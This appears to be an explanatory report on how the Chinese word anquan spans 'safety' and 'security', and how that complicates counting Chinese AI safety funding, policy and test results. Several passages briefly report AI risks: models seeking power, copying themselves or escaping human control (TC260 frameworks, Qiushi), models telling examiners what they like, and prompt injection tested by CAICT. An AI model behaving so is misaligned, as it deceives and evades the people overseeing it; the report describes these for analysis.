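# The Chinese word anquan and the counting of AI safety and AI security funding

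## The Chinese word anquan and the English words safety and security

The Chinese phrase 人工智能安全 can be correctly translated as either "AI safety" or "AI security". 人工智能 means artificial intelligence, and 安全 (anquan) is the everyday word for both safety and security, so the phrase alone does not show which one a writer means. In *State of AI Safety in China*, a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI risk, the term covers everything English speakers discuss as AI safety, which concerns broad harm from accidents and misuse. It also covers AI security, the work of protecting AI systems from attack and compromise.

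The ambiguity of anquan between safety and security seldom matters in conversation, but it matters when someone counts funding. Chinese state bodies announce research grants for 人工智能安全, and such a grant may pay for a study of why chatbots deceive people, a defence against model theft, or a filter that removes political speech. Anyone who wants to know how much China spends on AI safety has to decide what each grant funded before including it in the total. Using the half-translated term "AI anquan" lets a writer leave that undecided until there is enough evidence.

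### How compounds settle the meaning

The two characters of anquan mean roughly "calm" or "peace" (安) and "whole" (全). Wiktionary's entry for *安全* gives "safe" and "secure" as adjectives and "safety" and "security" as nouns. Its examples include the slogan "safety comes first", occupational health and safety, and the security check. Chinese speakers apply the word to things as readily as to people and states. Liu (2023), for example, mentions the anquan of houses, roads and bridges in *国家安全学理论中概念及其定义的几个问题*, an article on problems of definition in Chinese national security studies. English "security" also has senses that anquan lacks, such as loan collateral and the securities that investors trade.

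Chinese readers can tell what anquan means because it usually follows another noun, and the pair has a long-established meaning. 交通安全 is traffic safety, 食品安全 is food safety, 网络安全 is cybersecurity and 国家安全 is national security. English distinguishes food safety (food that doesn't make people ill) from food security (having enough to eat) by changing the second word. Chinese keeps anquan and changes the first word, using 食品 (foodstuffs) for food safety and 粮食 (grain) for food security. 食品安全 therefore covers hygiene inspection, while 粮食安全 covers grain storage and farm policy.

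Legislators sometimes fix the meaning of a compound containing anquan themselves. MIIT's *全民国家安全教育法治宣传手册* (2022), a public-education handbook from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, reprints fifteen laws, five of them with anquan in the title. One of the five is usually called the Nuclear Safety Law in English, and the others are the National Security, Cybersecurity, Data Security and Biosecurity Laws. Article 3 of the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国数据安全法* (2021), the Data Security Law, defines data anquan (数据安全) as taking the necessary measures to keep data effectively protected and lawfully used, together with the ability to keep it that way.

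AI anquan has not settled in this way, and the grammar of the compounds helps to explain why. In some compounds the noun before anquan names something that might do harm, such as spoiled food or a car in traffic. In others it names something people want to protect, such as data, grain supplies or the state. Artificial intelligence can be either, since a model can injure or mislead people, and a thief can steal it or an attacker corrupt it. The compound for biology, 生物安全, is ambiguous in the same way. When Communist Party leaders listed it among threats to public safety in a July 2024 policy decision, the official English version translated it as "biosafety and biosecurity". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, describes AI anquan as ranging from the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests in international debate to the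 cybersecurity of models and the policing of politically sensitive content.

### What engineers mean by the two English words

Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and railway signals have distinguished safety from security for decades. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All anquan Is the Same"), collects the standard definitions and argues that Chinese engineers should adopt a separate word for security. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write standards, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, where risk combines the probability and severity of harm. Safety in this sense does not require zero risk, because eliminating all risk would make products such as cars unusable. The usual reference for security is ISO/IEC 27000, which covers only information security, defined as preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Security in general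 also covers guards, locks, supply chains and disgruntled insiders.

Safety and security engineers also use different methods. A safety engineer looks for hazards, works out failure rates and argues that the remaining risk is tolerable. A security engineer starts with the assets and the people who might want them, then maps the routes an attacker could take. An attacker, unlike a faulty brake sensor, studies the defences and tries another way in.

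*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a short test that separates safety from security in most cases. In what Bloomfield and Rushby call the classical sense of critical-systems engineering, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. Zhao adopts the test but warns that it is not a complete definition.

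Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian at dusk because its software, though not malfunctioning, recognises pedestrians poorly in that light. This is a safety failure, since the car harms someone outside it. It would be a security failure if an attacker got past the signature check on an over-the-air software update and changed the threshold at which the car treats a shape as an obstacle, since the harm would then come from outside the car. The attacker's update may cause the same collision. Zhao uses the tampered update to show how a security threat can defeat a safety claim that looked complete when only hazards were considered. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) divides this chain of events at the moment of damage, treating the origin as a security failure and the resulting harm to people outside as a safety matter. A research grant for better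 signature checks in cars would therefore fund security work with a safety benefit, but a Chinese applicant could accurately title either that project or one on recognising pedestrians at dusk 自动驾驶安全, "self-driving anquan".

Some researchers draw the line by intention instead. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintentional failures to safety and deliberate attacks to security. The two tests mostly agree but differ on misuse. If a chatbot helps someone make a poison, the direction test treats this as a safety problem, because nobody has broken into the system and the harm goes outward. By intention it looks like a security problem, because the user is malicious. Bloomfield and Rushby say safety must cover consequences that rogue users set off, and Concordia AI also classifies misuse under safety. Direction is also easier to apply to grant topics, which more often describe what a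 project should protect than whose motives it should guard against.

On that basis, safety is freedom from intolerable harm caused by a system, with or without an attacker. Security is the protection of systems, assets or states against hostile or unauthorised action. English usage doesn't always follow these definitions. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that the AI community uses "safety" for a wide range of harms, and in 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Still, an English writer has to pick one of the words, while a Chinese writer can use anquan without choosing between the two meanings, often without noticing that there is a choice.

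### Six meanings of AI anquan

The grant-funded projects in China described as AI anquan vary too much to be sorted into just safety and security. Six meanings of the term cover most of them.

| Meaning | What the work is for | Example of a project | Nearest Chinese term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident prevention | Stopping an AI system from causing harm through failure, error or poor design | Testing a driving system in fog | 功能安全 (functional safety) |
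| Alignment | Making an AI system pursue the aims and values its makers intend | Training a model not to deceive its users | 对齐 |
| Protection of AI systems | Defending models and their data against attack, theft or manipulation | Detecting poisoned training data | 模型安全 |
| Cybersecurity | Protecting networks, computers and data in general, with or without AI | Finding flaws in a power company's network | 网络安全 |
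| Content control | Detecting or preventing output that the state forbids or considers harmful | Filtering a chatbot's answers | 内容安全 |
| National security | Protecting the state, including Communist Party rule and social stability | Assessing foreign influence through AI services | 国家安全 |

The Chinese term for alignment, AI对齐, does not contain the word anquan. Murphy translates it as "AI alignment" in *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*, a reference list for translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A search of grant titles for anquan can therefore miss a project on alignment, and it can return one on firewalls because anquan also means security.

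Accident prevention and alignment both fall on the safety side of the direction test, but they address different failures. A medical model that misreads a scan has made an error, which is a problem for accident prevention. A model that has learned to give the answer its examiners like, whether or not it is true, may be working very well at the wrong task, which is an alignment problem. Protection of AI systems and cybersecurity both fall on the security side, but they protect different assets. Cybersecurity covers a hospital's patient database, for example, even if the hospital has no AI models. The two overlap because model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) sit on ordinary servers, and a thief may reach them through an ordinary network flaw.

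Content control is hard to classify with this test. A filter that stops a chatbot from producing hate speech looks like safety work, because hate speech harms people around the chatbot. In China, however, content control covers much more. According to a translators' note in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of a draft national standard for generative AI services, the draft mainly aims to prevent harms that include pornography, bullying, defamation, copyright infringement and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. Blocking such criticism protects the state from speech, which is security in the Chinese official sense, and the same filter may enforce the whole list. Analysts cannot split the cost of that filter precisely between safety and security, so it is better to treat content control as a separate meaning of anquan. The draft's full title contains anquan twice, once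 in the fixed compound for cybersecurity and once on its own, where CSET's translators chose "safety".

### Making AI anquan and using AI for anquan

All six meanings describe a project's goal. Projects also differ in the role AI plays in reaching it. AI may be the thing that needs to become safe or secure, or it may be a tool for making something else safe or secure, such as software that spots intruders on a network, cameras that look for smoke in a warehouse, or face recognition for the police. The second kind is AI for anquan, and it can be a large business in places where nobody is studying the dangers of AI.

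Careful Chinese writers use a verb to distinguish using AI for security from making AI itself safe. GSMA's *AI in Security* (2021), a casebook from the mobile operators' trade association, has the Chinese title 人工智能赋能安全, in which 赋能 ("to empower") shows that AI is the tool. Titles without such a verb can be ambiguous. 人工智能安全应用, for example, could equally mean "safe use of AI" or "applications of AI to security". One document can also cover both kinds of work. *人工智能数据安全白皮书* (2019), a white paper on AI and data security from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, discusses the risks that AI brings to data and then the use of AI to protect data, and expresses the hope that the two will reinforce each other. This is sensible engineering policy, but a budget line under such a heading may contain no research on making AI itself safer.

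Self-driving cars again show why AI's role in a project is a separate question from which of the six meanings applies. A system that watches a driver's eyes for signs of sleep uses AI to prevent accidents, so its purpose is safety in the ordinary sense, but the project is about tired drivers. Studying whether the eye-tracking model itself fails at night, or for drivers with glasses, would be a separate project.

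### National security in official Chinese use

Of the six meanings, English readers are most likely to misjudge national security, because the official Chinese concept covers far more than spies and armies. Liu recalls that China's 1993 National Security Law dealt entirely with counter-espionage, and that some scholars concluded that national security simply meant counter-espionage. In November 2014 legislators turned that statute into the Counter-Espionage Law, and on 1 July 2015 they passed a new National Security Law with a much larger scope. The change followed Xi Jinping's announcement in 2014 of a "holistic" or "comprehensive" approach to national security. In *关于《中华人民共和国国家安全法（草案）》的说明*, the official explanation of the draft, Li (2015) told legislators that the concept had grown richer than at any time in history. Li said the country faced pressure to defend its sovereignty and development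 interests abroad and to maintain political security and social stability at home.

Article 2 of the new law defines national security as a condition and an ability. In DigiChina's English translation, *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), the condition is that the national regime, sovereignty, unity and territorial integrity, the people's welfare, sustained economic and social development, and "other major State interests" are free from danger and from internal and external threats. The ability is the state's capacity to keep them so. The translation omits the word 相对, "relatively", which appears in the Chinese text, the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国国家安全法* (2015). The law therefore requires a relative absence of danger, which is close to the engineers' tolerable risk, but applied to a state.

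The order of the list matters, since the regime comes before the people's welfare. Article 3 makes the security of the people the purpose of the work and political security its foundation, Article 4 puts the work under Party leadership, and Article 15 directs the state to punish subversion. In Decoding China's *Security*, a 2025 dictionary entry for European readers, Hellström notes that "national security" and "state security" are the same phrase in Chinese, and concludes that the concept ultimately protects the Party's hold on power. Chinese officials describe the people's security as the ultimate goal, but they openly include the Party's rule in what is to be protected. The State Council Information Office's *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025), a government white paper, has a section on safeguarding the Party's ruling position and the socialist system, and another in the same chapter on keeping emerging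 fields 安全可靠, "safe (or secure) and reliable". The holistic approach extends to artificial intelligence, as The Diplomat (2025) explains in a commentary on the white paper.

A reference to national security in a Chinese document, such as a research budget, need not mean military or secret work, because the 2015 law has articles on grain reserves, financial risk, pollution and public health emergencies. The law also combines several of the six meanings. Article 25, on network and information security, requires the state to act against hacking and the theft of secrets and, in the same sentence, against spreading "unlawful or harmful information". For an official working from that article, a grant to counter intrusion and a grant to counter forbidden speech serve the same task.

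### The funders and their call guides

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), founded in 1986, is the main state funder of basic research and one of three channels of central government money often mentioned in discussions of Chinese AI research. Most of its grants go to university and institute researchers who propose their own subjects and compete under peer review, though it also runs special programmes on themes it chooses. It has been under the Ministry of Science and Technology since 2018.

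The National Key R&D Program (国家重点研发计划) is more directive, because teams of universities, institutes and companies usually bid for topics that officials and expert panels have already written, with targets included. The government created the programme in 2016 by merging older schemes, including the 863 programme for high technology and the 973 programme for basic research. It consists of many themed "key special projects" (重点专项), one of which dealt with cyberspace anquan.

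The national major programme on new-generation AI is one of the long-term projects under "Science and Technology Innovation 2030". It grew out of the State Council's 2017 plan for AI development and issued its first call for proposals in 2018. It is the only one of the three devoted entirely to AI, so it includes topics on AI anquan alongside topics on chips, algorithms and robots.

All three publish call guides (项目指南), which set out the topics of a grant round, who may apply, how long projects last, and roughly how many projects the funder will support and with how much money. For a directed programme, the entry for each topic typically describes the research wanted and the results expected, and a few lines are often enough to show whether the anquan in the heading concerns pedestrian safety, hacking or forbidden speech. Guides are published before anyone applies, so they show what the state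 asked for, which may differ from what the funded projects delivered.

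## What Chinese policy documents and tests include under AI anquan

The most detailed official list of what AI anquan covers is in the 人工智能安全治理框架, which the standards committee TC260 published in September 2024 with its own English version, titled "AI Safety Governance Framework". TC260 writes China's cybersecurity standards and works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the framework is not binding, but TC260 drafted a plan of technical standards from it within four months.

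### The 26 risks of the 2024 framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks in two groups of 13. "Inherent" risks arise from the technology: six from models and algorithms, four from data and three from the systems on which AI runs. "Application" risks arise from its use: five cyberspace, three real-world, two cognitive and three ethical. These headings do not correspond one-to-one with the six meanings of AI anquan, so the distribution below places each risk under the meaning that best fits its main concern.

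| Meaning | Number | Risks in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accident prevention | 6 | Results nobody can explain; bias; poor robustness; invented or unreliable output; badly labelled training data; failures in traffic, medicine, finance and energy |
| Alignment | 1 | AI becoming uncontrollable in the future |
| Protection of AI systems | 6 | Theft and tampering; adversarial attack; poisoned or improper training data; backdoors; attacks on computing infrastructure; flaws passed on when developers reuse a model |
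| Cybersecurity | 4 | Illegal collection of data; data leaks; staff entering secrets into AI services; AI-assisted cyberattacks |
| Content control | 2 | False, harmful or illegal output; unlabelled output that misleads people or defeats identity checks |
| National security | 4 | Foreign disruption of chip and software supplies; help with weapons; cognitive warfare; upheaval in the traditional social order |
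| None of the six | 3 | Help with ordinary crime; "information cocoons"; discrimination by profiling |

Several risks could go in a different row, because TC260 often covers accidents and attacks in the same entry. Its robustness entry covers both changing conditions and malicious interference, such as fog or sabotage affecting a driving system. The training data entry combines poisoning by attackers with illegal content that nobody planted. Cognitive warfare, which here means spreading fake news and extremist material to undermine another country, could equally count as content control.

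Seven of the 26 items on the list concern accident prevention or alignment. If help with crime, weapons and cyberattacks also counts as safety, as misuse does for Concordia AI, the number rises to ten. Even then, the other 16 items concern something else.

However, the number of entries is a poor guide to priorities. Content control has only two entries, yet Sheehan and Singer call control over politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI regulations. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a review finding that those regulations share an emphasis on content safety over other kinds of risk. The framework shows which subjects can be called AI anquan, but not how much effort or money each receives.

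### Safety and security in the official English text

The Chinese title contains anquan once, and TC260 translates it as "safety". Inside the document, the English alternates between "safety", "security" and "safety and security". The opening principles include "equal emphasis on development and security", a translation of the stock official phrase 发展和安全并重. A chapter on "AI safety risks" reappears in the closing table as "AI Safety and Security Risks", and a recommendation to train "AI safety talents" becomes one to train talent in "AI safety and security", with no change of subject in either case.

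In TC260's entry on "information and content safety", a single use of anquan covers several kinds of harm. TC260 lists false information, discrimination and privacy leaks, and says they threaten citizens' lives and property, national security and "ideological security". An engineer would call the harm to citizens a safety matter, while ideological security belongs to the Party's concept of national security. The proposed remedy for both is control over what a model produces.

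The English text comes close to the engineers' distinction only once, in a recommendation on emergency response that mentions "AI safety hazards" alongside "AI security threats".

### Where loss of human control appears

The last of the 26 risks in version 1.0 is that a capable AI system escapes its makers. It is the third of the "ethical risks", after discrimination and disruption of the social order. TC260 describes an AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to seize control from people. The technical countermeasure listed for this risk is that AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas should have efficient emergency management and control measures. TC260 also asks developers for "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" to control value and ethical risks. Alignment research therefore falls within AI anquan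 as TC260 defines it, but takes up very little of the document.

Version 2.0, which TC260 released on 15 September 2025 with China's national computer emergency response centre, discusses loss of control at greater length. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European standards liaison office in China, the new version keeps the inherent and application risks and adds a third class of "derivative" risks, meaning the wider effects of mass adoption on society and the environment. It also introduces five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes the derivative class to version 1.0 as well, but that 2024 text has only two classes.

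*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang 2025), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes the new passages. TC260 now says it cannot rule out a sudden leap in AI's intelligence that leads it to compete with humanity for control. A new governance principle is to keep applications trustworthy and prevent loss of control. According to Sheehan and Singer, an appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first among its principles, with people keeping the final decision at critical stages. The countermeasures are also more concrete and now include "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

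TC260 also uses "loss of control" in English for two quite different things. Version 1.0 lists it among the faults that improper use or outside attack may cause in fields such as transport and medicine. Version 2.0 uses it for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which terrorists might extract from a model. A search for the phrase to find material on alignment would therefore also return these two passages.

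Most of what version 2.0 adds is unrelated to alignment or attackers. The derivative class includes falling demand for labour, data centres' use of electricity, land and water, the loss of independent learning, and users' emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots. By this standard, a grant to study the water use of data centres could carry the label AI anquan. It fits none of the six meanings, and an English reader would probably call it environmental policy.

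In a commentary on the CAC's website, which Jiang summarises, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that version 2.0 aims to guard national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity under one framework. Sheehan and Singer suggest that these aims fit together for the Party because an AI that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control. On that view, alignment is part of national security, though a Western researcher might do the same technical work without thinking about the state.

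*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published in November, describes TC260's version 3.0. It keeps the three classes of version 2.0 and adds a dedicated framework for the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

### The cybersecurity setting

The 2024 and 2025 versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out during China's annual cybersecurity week, and TC260, the committee that published them, has *anquan* in its name. China Daily reported the 2024 launch as "AI security governance". Its story was about making AI itself safe, but it also covered the use of AI for *anquan*, quoting an executive of the network security firm Topsec on how AI can detect cyber threats. TC260 later included *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to *anquan* in AI applications, in its series of cybersecurity practice guides, although the organisations that drafted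 it include two large banks and the data centres of the health and emergency management authorities.

Legislators made a similar choice in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, which contains a new article on AI anquan and development. *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, a commentary by the legal scholar Zou Xuegeng (2026), sets out the article's first paragraph. The state is to support basic AI theory and key algorithms, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, strengthen risk monitoring and anquan supervision, and promote AI applications. Most of these tasks are about development, so a programme could cite the article as its legal basis, spend its money on computing power and still belong under the heading of AI anquan and development.

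### What CAICT tests

CAICT, the state research institute behind the 2019 white paper on AI and data security, also tests models. It began a benchmark for AI anquan in April 2024 and runs evaluations with an industry alliance. In 2026 it invited companies to register their products for tests in June and July, and would then issue certificates and publish results. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, gives the five categories with an example of each.

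- Internal anquan covers the models themselves, including the safety or security of models that write code.
- Platform anquan includes the trustworthiness of platforms on which developers build large models.
- Application anquan covers products, such as smartphones with AI features.
- AI-empowered anquan includes tests of automated safety or security work by AI agents.
- Infrastructure anquan includes an assessment of the "AI coding autonomy rate".

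The fourth category is AI for anquan, as the word "empowered" indicates, and a good score means that an agent does security work well. An agent could be excellent at finding intruders and still be unreliable or easy to hijack, which are matters for the first category. A count of CAICT's certificates as evidence of safer AI should therefore exclude those in the fourth category. The example for the fifth category is harder to place. Its English name suggests a measure of how much code an AI writes unaided, but Chinese officials also use 自主, "autonomous", for independence from foreign technology. If the name translates that word, the test may concern supply chains.

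The best-known results are CAICT's July 2025 evaluations of 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen series and four from Zhipu's GLM series. CAICT rated one model a controllable risk, three low, nine medium and two high. Ding describes these as assessments of coding models, so the grades concern the risks of using AI to write software. A coding model might give an honest programmer vulnerable code or help a criminal write malware, and both are chiefly cybersecurity problems. It would be misleading to cite the two high ratings as evidence about deception or loss of control. CAICT also anonymises most of its results, so outsiders cannot easily check the reasons for a particular grade.

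CAICT's other work under the same label covers a much wider range of problems. Its first tests in 2024 examined how well models withstood attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text that a model reads. In a joint test of DeepSeek's R1 model with the company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content security risk. It also reports a finding by Peking University researchers that a harmless question about paths in a tree could send R1 into endless reasoning. A student might trigger this by accident, or an attacker might do so on purpose to waste computing power, and the word anquan covers both cases.

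Alignment was in the first benchmark as well. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the April 2024 version included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", whereas the May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, or models inventing facts. Ding first thought the benchmark was shrinking, but corrected this after finding the coding tests. Like the coding tests, the hallucination tests covered fifteen models, so the two rounds are easy to confuse. All fifteen models invented facts more than 10% of the time. The 2025 report itself, whose four authors came from CAICT, the industry alliance, the industry ministry and the police ministry, lists "value alignment lapses" (价值对齐失效) among the unknown risks of more capable models.

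CAICT treats AI anquan as a subject of its own, but describes it by comparison with other kinds of security. The preface to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025) says that its sources of risk are more complex than those of traditional cybersecurity and data security, its defences less developed and its testing harder. Another centre under the industry ministry began building its own benchmark in July 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Content safety and value alignment are listed separately but may overlap in practice, depending on whose values the testers choose.

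### The security minister's six risks

Anquan has a narrower meaning, or at least a different emphasis, when the writer is responsible for state security. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published an essay on AI in a CAC magazine. *人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (Gelonghui, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, reproduces his list of six risks, which begins with political security. He writes that hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to mass-produce political rumours and stir up antagonism, and that this directly threatens China's political, institutional and ideological security. In the table's terms, this is content control for national security.

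The second risk is cyberattack. Chen Yixin names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that software flaws are now being found on an industrial scale. The third is espionage, which includes open-source agent tools that let outsiders take over a device and Chinese users who enter sensitive data into foreign AI services. The fourth is technological imbalance, by which Chen Yixin means export controls and other restrictions that foreign governments justify on national security grounds. The fifth, disruption of social governance, is the closest to safety and covers opaque algorithms, biased results and unclear responsibility for automated decisions. The sixth is the changing nature of war.

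None of the six headings in the state security minister's essay is about models that pursue their own aims. This is weak evidence about Chinese policy as a whole, since such a minister can be expected to write about spies and subversion. It is better evidence that the phrase "AI anquan" can be used with almost no reference to safety. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported the essay abroad as a warning about political, economic and social stability.

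The other sense still appears in the essay's introduction. Cowhig (2026), in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translates Chen Yixin's account of Xi Jinping's views, in which security is the "baseline requirement" of AI policy and AI should develop in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable" way. Xi's usual wording for the second phrase is 有益、安全、公平, so the translation uses "safe" for anquan here, though it uses "security" everywhere else.

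Chen Yixin's recommendations matter more for counting funding. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists a supervision platform for monitoring and early warning, stronger security reviews, new legislation, and more research into the basic principles and key technologies of AI, including computing chips and software. In this programme, designing a domestic chip contributes to AI anquan because it removes a foreign government's leverage. An American budget would probably not list chip design under AI safety, but it might well list it under national security.

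### Human control in Party writing

Two months before that essay, Xi had given anquan a rather different emphasis. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17 July 2026, he asked that AI always remain under human control and that governments build systems of law, monitoring, early warning and emergency response against misuse. *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (Xinhua, 2026), the state news agency's commentary on the speech, gives more ordinary examples of the risks, such as biased algorithms, information cocoons and the abuse of personal data. Xi also used the word anquan to criticize foreign restrictions on technology, objecting to countries that stretch the concept of national security in AI and put their own security above that of others.

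*Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, went further in a November 2026 essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. This danger comes from the AI system itself, not from a foreign enemy or forbidden speech, so the concern belongs with alignment. TC260 had described the same danger as a future one in both 2024 and 2025. Analysts disagree about whether such passages mean that Chinese and Western concerns are converging, but the essay at least shows that this meaning of anquan has reached the Party's own theoretical writing.

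Chinese researchers can also pursue a safety question with national security money. Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, a paper from the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, uses the Chernobyl nuclear accident as a metaphor for an AI disaster. Weng proposes transparent algorithms, safety thresholds, worst-case planning and redundancy to keep one fault from bringing down the whole system. Most of these are accident-prevention measures familiar from nuclear engineering. The funding came from a major National Social Science Fund project on modernising the legal system for national security. Sorting by grant title would therefore put the project under national security, although at least Weng's paper could reasonably be counted as safety work.

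## How translators choose between safety and security

Anquan can mean "safety" or "security", so anyone translating 人工智能安全 into English has to choose between them or find a way around the choice. Some translators use one English word throughout a document, while others decide each time anquan appears. Some print both words, as "safety/security", and others pick one and explain the choice in a note. Translators often combine these practices, as CSET does in most of the examples below.

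The translator's choice affects counts of Chinese work because many foreign analysts search in English. Someone compiling a list of AI safety documents may never open one whose English title uses "AI security", even though its Chinese title could equally be translated as "AI safety".

### One English word throughout

DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), an English version of excerpts from CAICT's *AI Security White Paper*, uses "security" for anquan almost everywhere, although the topics vary widely. DigiChina is a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy. The white paper begins its history of AI anquan with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, rules to stop robots from harming people. It then lists unexplainable algorithms, biased training data and leaks of private data as security risks, and counts unemployment caused by AI as a "societal security" risk. Its "security applications"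 of AI include intrusion detection, censorship, credit assessment and the monitoring of public opinion.

An English reader who knows only the title would expect a paper about hacking. Using the one word "security" lets the reader follow a single Chinese concept through the text and see how much CAICT includes in it. But the translators sometimes used "safety" instead, writing "public safety" in several places and "safety supervision" for pilot schemes on self-driving and service robots.

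CSET has used both words as its default at different times. Around May 2020 it published a translation of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019) by CESI, a standards institute under China's industry ministry. A working group under TC260 had initiated the white paper. A translator's note says that "security" suits most of the paper and that the translation uses it wherever the choice is debatable. In 2023 the same translation company and the same editor, Ben Murphy, worked on another TC260 document and mostly used "safety".

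Translating *anquan* as "security" in the title of the 2019 white paper and as "safety" in the title of the 2023 document is defensible, since the white paper focuses on threats and the later document on what chatbots produce. But a reader who saw only the English titles might conclude that the committee had moved from AI security to AI safety, even though both Chinese titles use the same word.

### The standard on generative AI services

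The later document sets out what companies must check before they offer chatbots or image generators to the Chinese public. CSET has translated all four versions. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) came out in October 2023. TC260 released a finished technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), on 29 February 2024. A draft national standard followed in May 2024, and the final standard, GB/T 45654—2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

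The core of the Chinese title, 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求, is the same in all four. From May 2024 it also has a prefix, 网络安全技术 ("Cybersecurity Technology"). The Chinese authors' own English title is "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". CSET changed "security" to "safety" and attached a note, which it has repeated word for word since 2023. The note says the standard is mainly about preventing "accidents or unforeseen problems", which CSET calls safety, and less about deliberate abuse or sabotage, which CSET calls security.

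CSET's note therefore separates the words by intention. The direction test, which depends on whether a system harms its surroundings or its surroundings harm it, can give a different answer, as it does for misuse. Both tests can be checked against the appendix to the standard, which lists the 31 risks that companies must look for in training data and model output.

| Group of risks | Number | Examples | What "safety" hides | What "security" hides |
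|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion; separatism; terrorism; pornography; false information | The state is protecting itself from speech | Some of this material harms ordinary readers |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age, occupation or health | Little | The problem is unfair treatment, often with no attacker |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement; leaked trade secrets; unfair competition | These are largely matters of business law | The same |
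| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health; defamation; loss of privacy | Some of this is data protection | People may suffer physical or mental harm |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Badly inaccurate or useless answers about medicine or finance | Nothing | These are ordinary errors |

Only the last two risks are plainly accidents. The other 29 are what the standard calls "illegal and unhealthy" information, which in this report's terms is mostly content control. A model can produce such content unprompted, which would fit CSET's description. It can also produce it at a user's request, which the standard addresses by requiring models to refuse questions obviously meant to elicit it.

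The testing rules require more work on political, moral and discrimination risks than on accuracy. Companies must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight political and moral risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The standard sets no minimum for the other 14 risks. The bank of test questions must have at least 2,000 entries, but only 40 need to cover the two accuracy risks. When companies screen training data, the 5% limit on bad material applies to the 29 content risks but not to accuracy.

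CSET's summaries are hard to reconcile with its note. Its summary of the draft national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), describes the standard as focused mainly on content the Party objects to, which few English readers would call accident prevention. Its summary of the final version instead describes a standard meant to improve "the safety and security" of these services.

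The introduction to the final standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), describes the dangers of generative AI as new *cybersecurity* risks. A cybersecurity committee sees whatever appears on a network as its responsibility, including a biased answer or a wrong diagnosis. This is why the drafters' own English title uses "security", but a foreign reader could take the standard for a guide to protecting models from hackers.

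#### Choosing word by word

In the body of the text, CSET's translators choose case by case. They write "security" for audits of code, software vulnerabilities and the separation of the computers that train a model from those that run it. This usually helps, because those passages concern attackers. The choices are less consistent where a passage covers both safety and security. In the May 2024 draft, the scope refers to requirements on "training data safety", but the chapter containing them is headed "Training Data Security Requirements". Within that chapter, data sources and annotation come under "safety" and data content under "security", although the content section deals with illegal material, copyright and personal information. The translation of the final version uses "safety" for the whole chapter.

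The final version similarly mixes the two terms in its rules for models that run on a user's own phone or computer. The rules call for an on-device "security module" whose first function is to carry out "safety reviews" of what the model generates, a form of content control.

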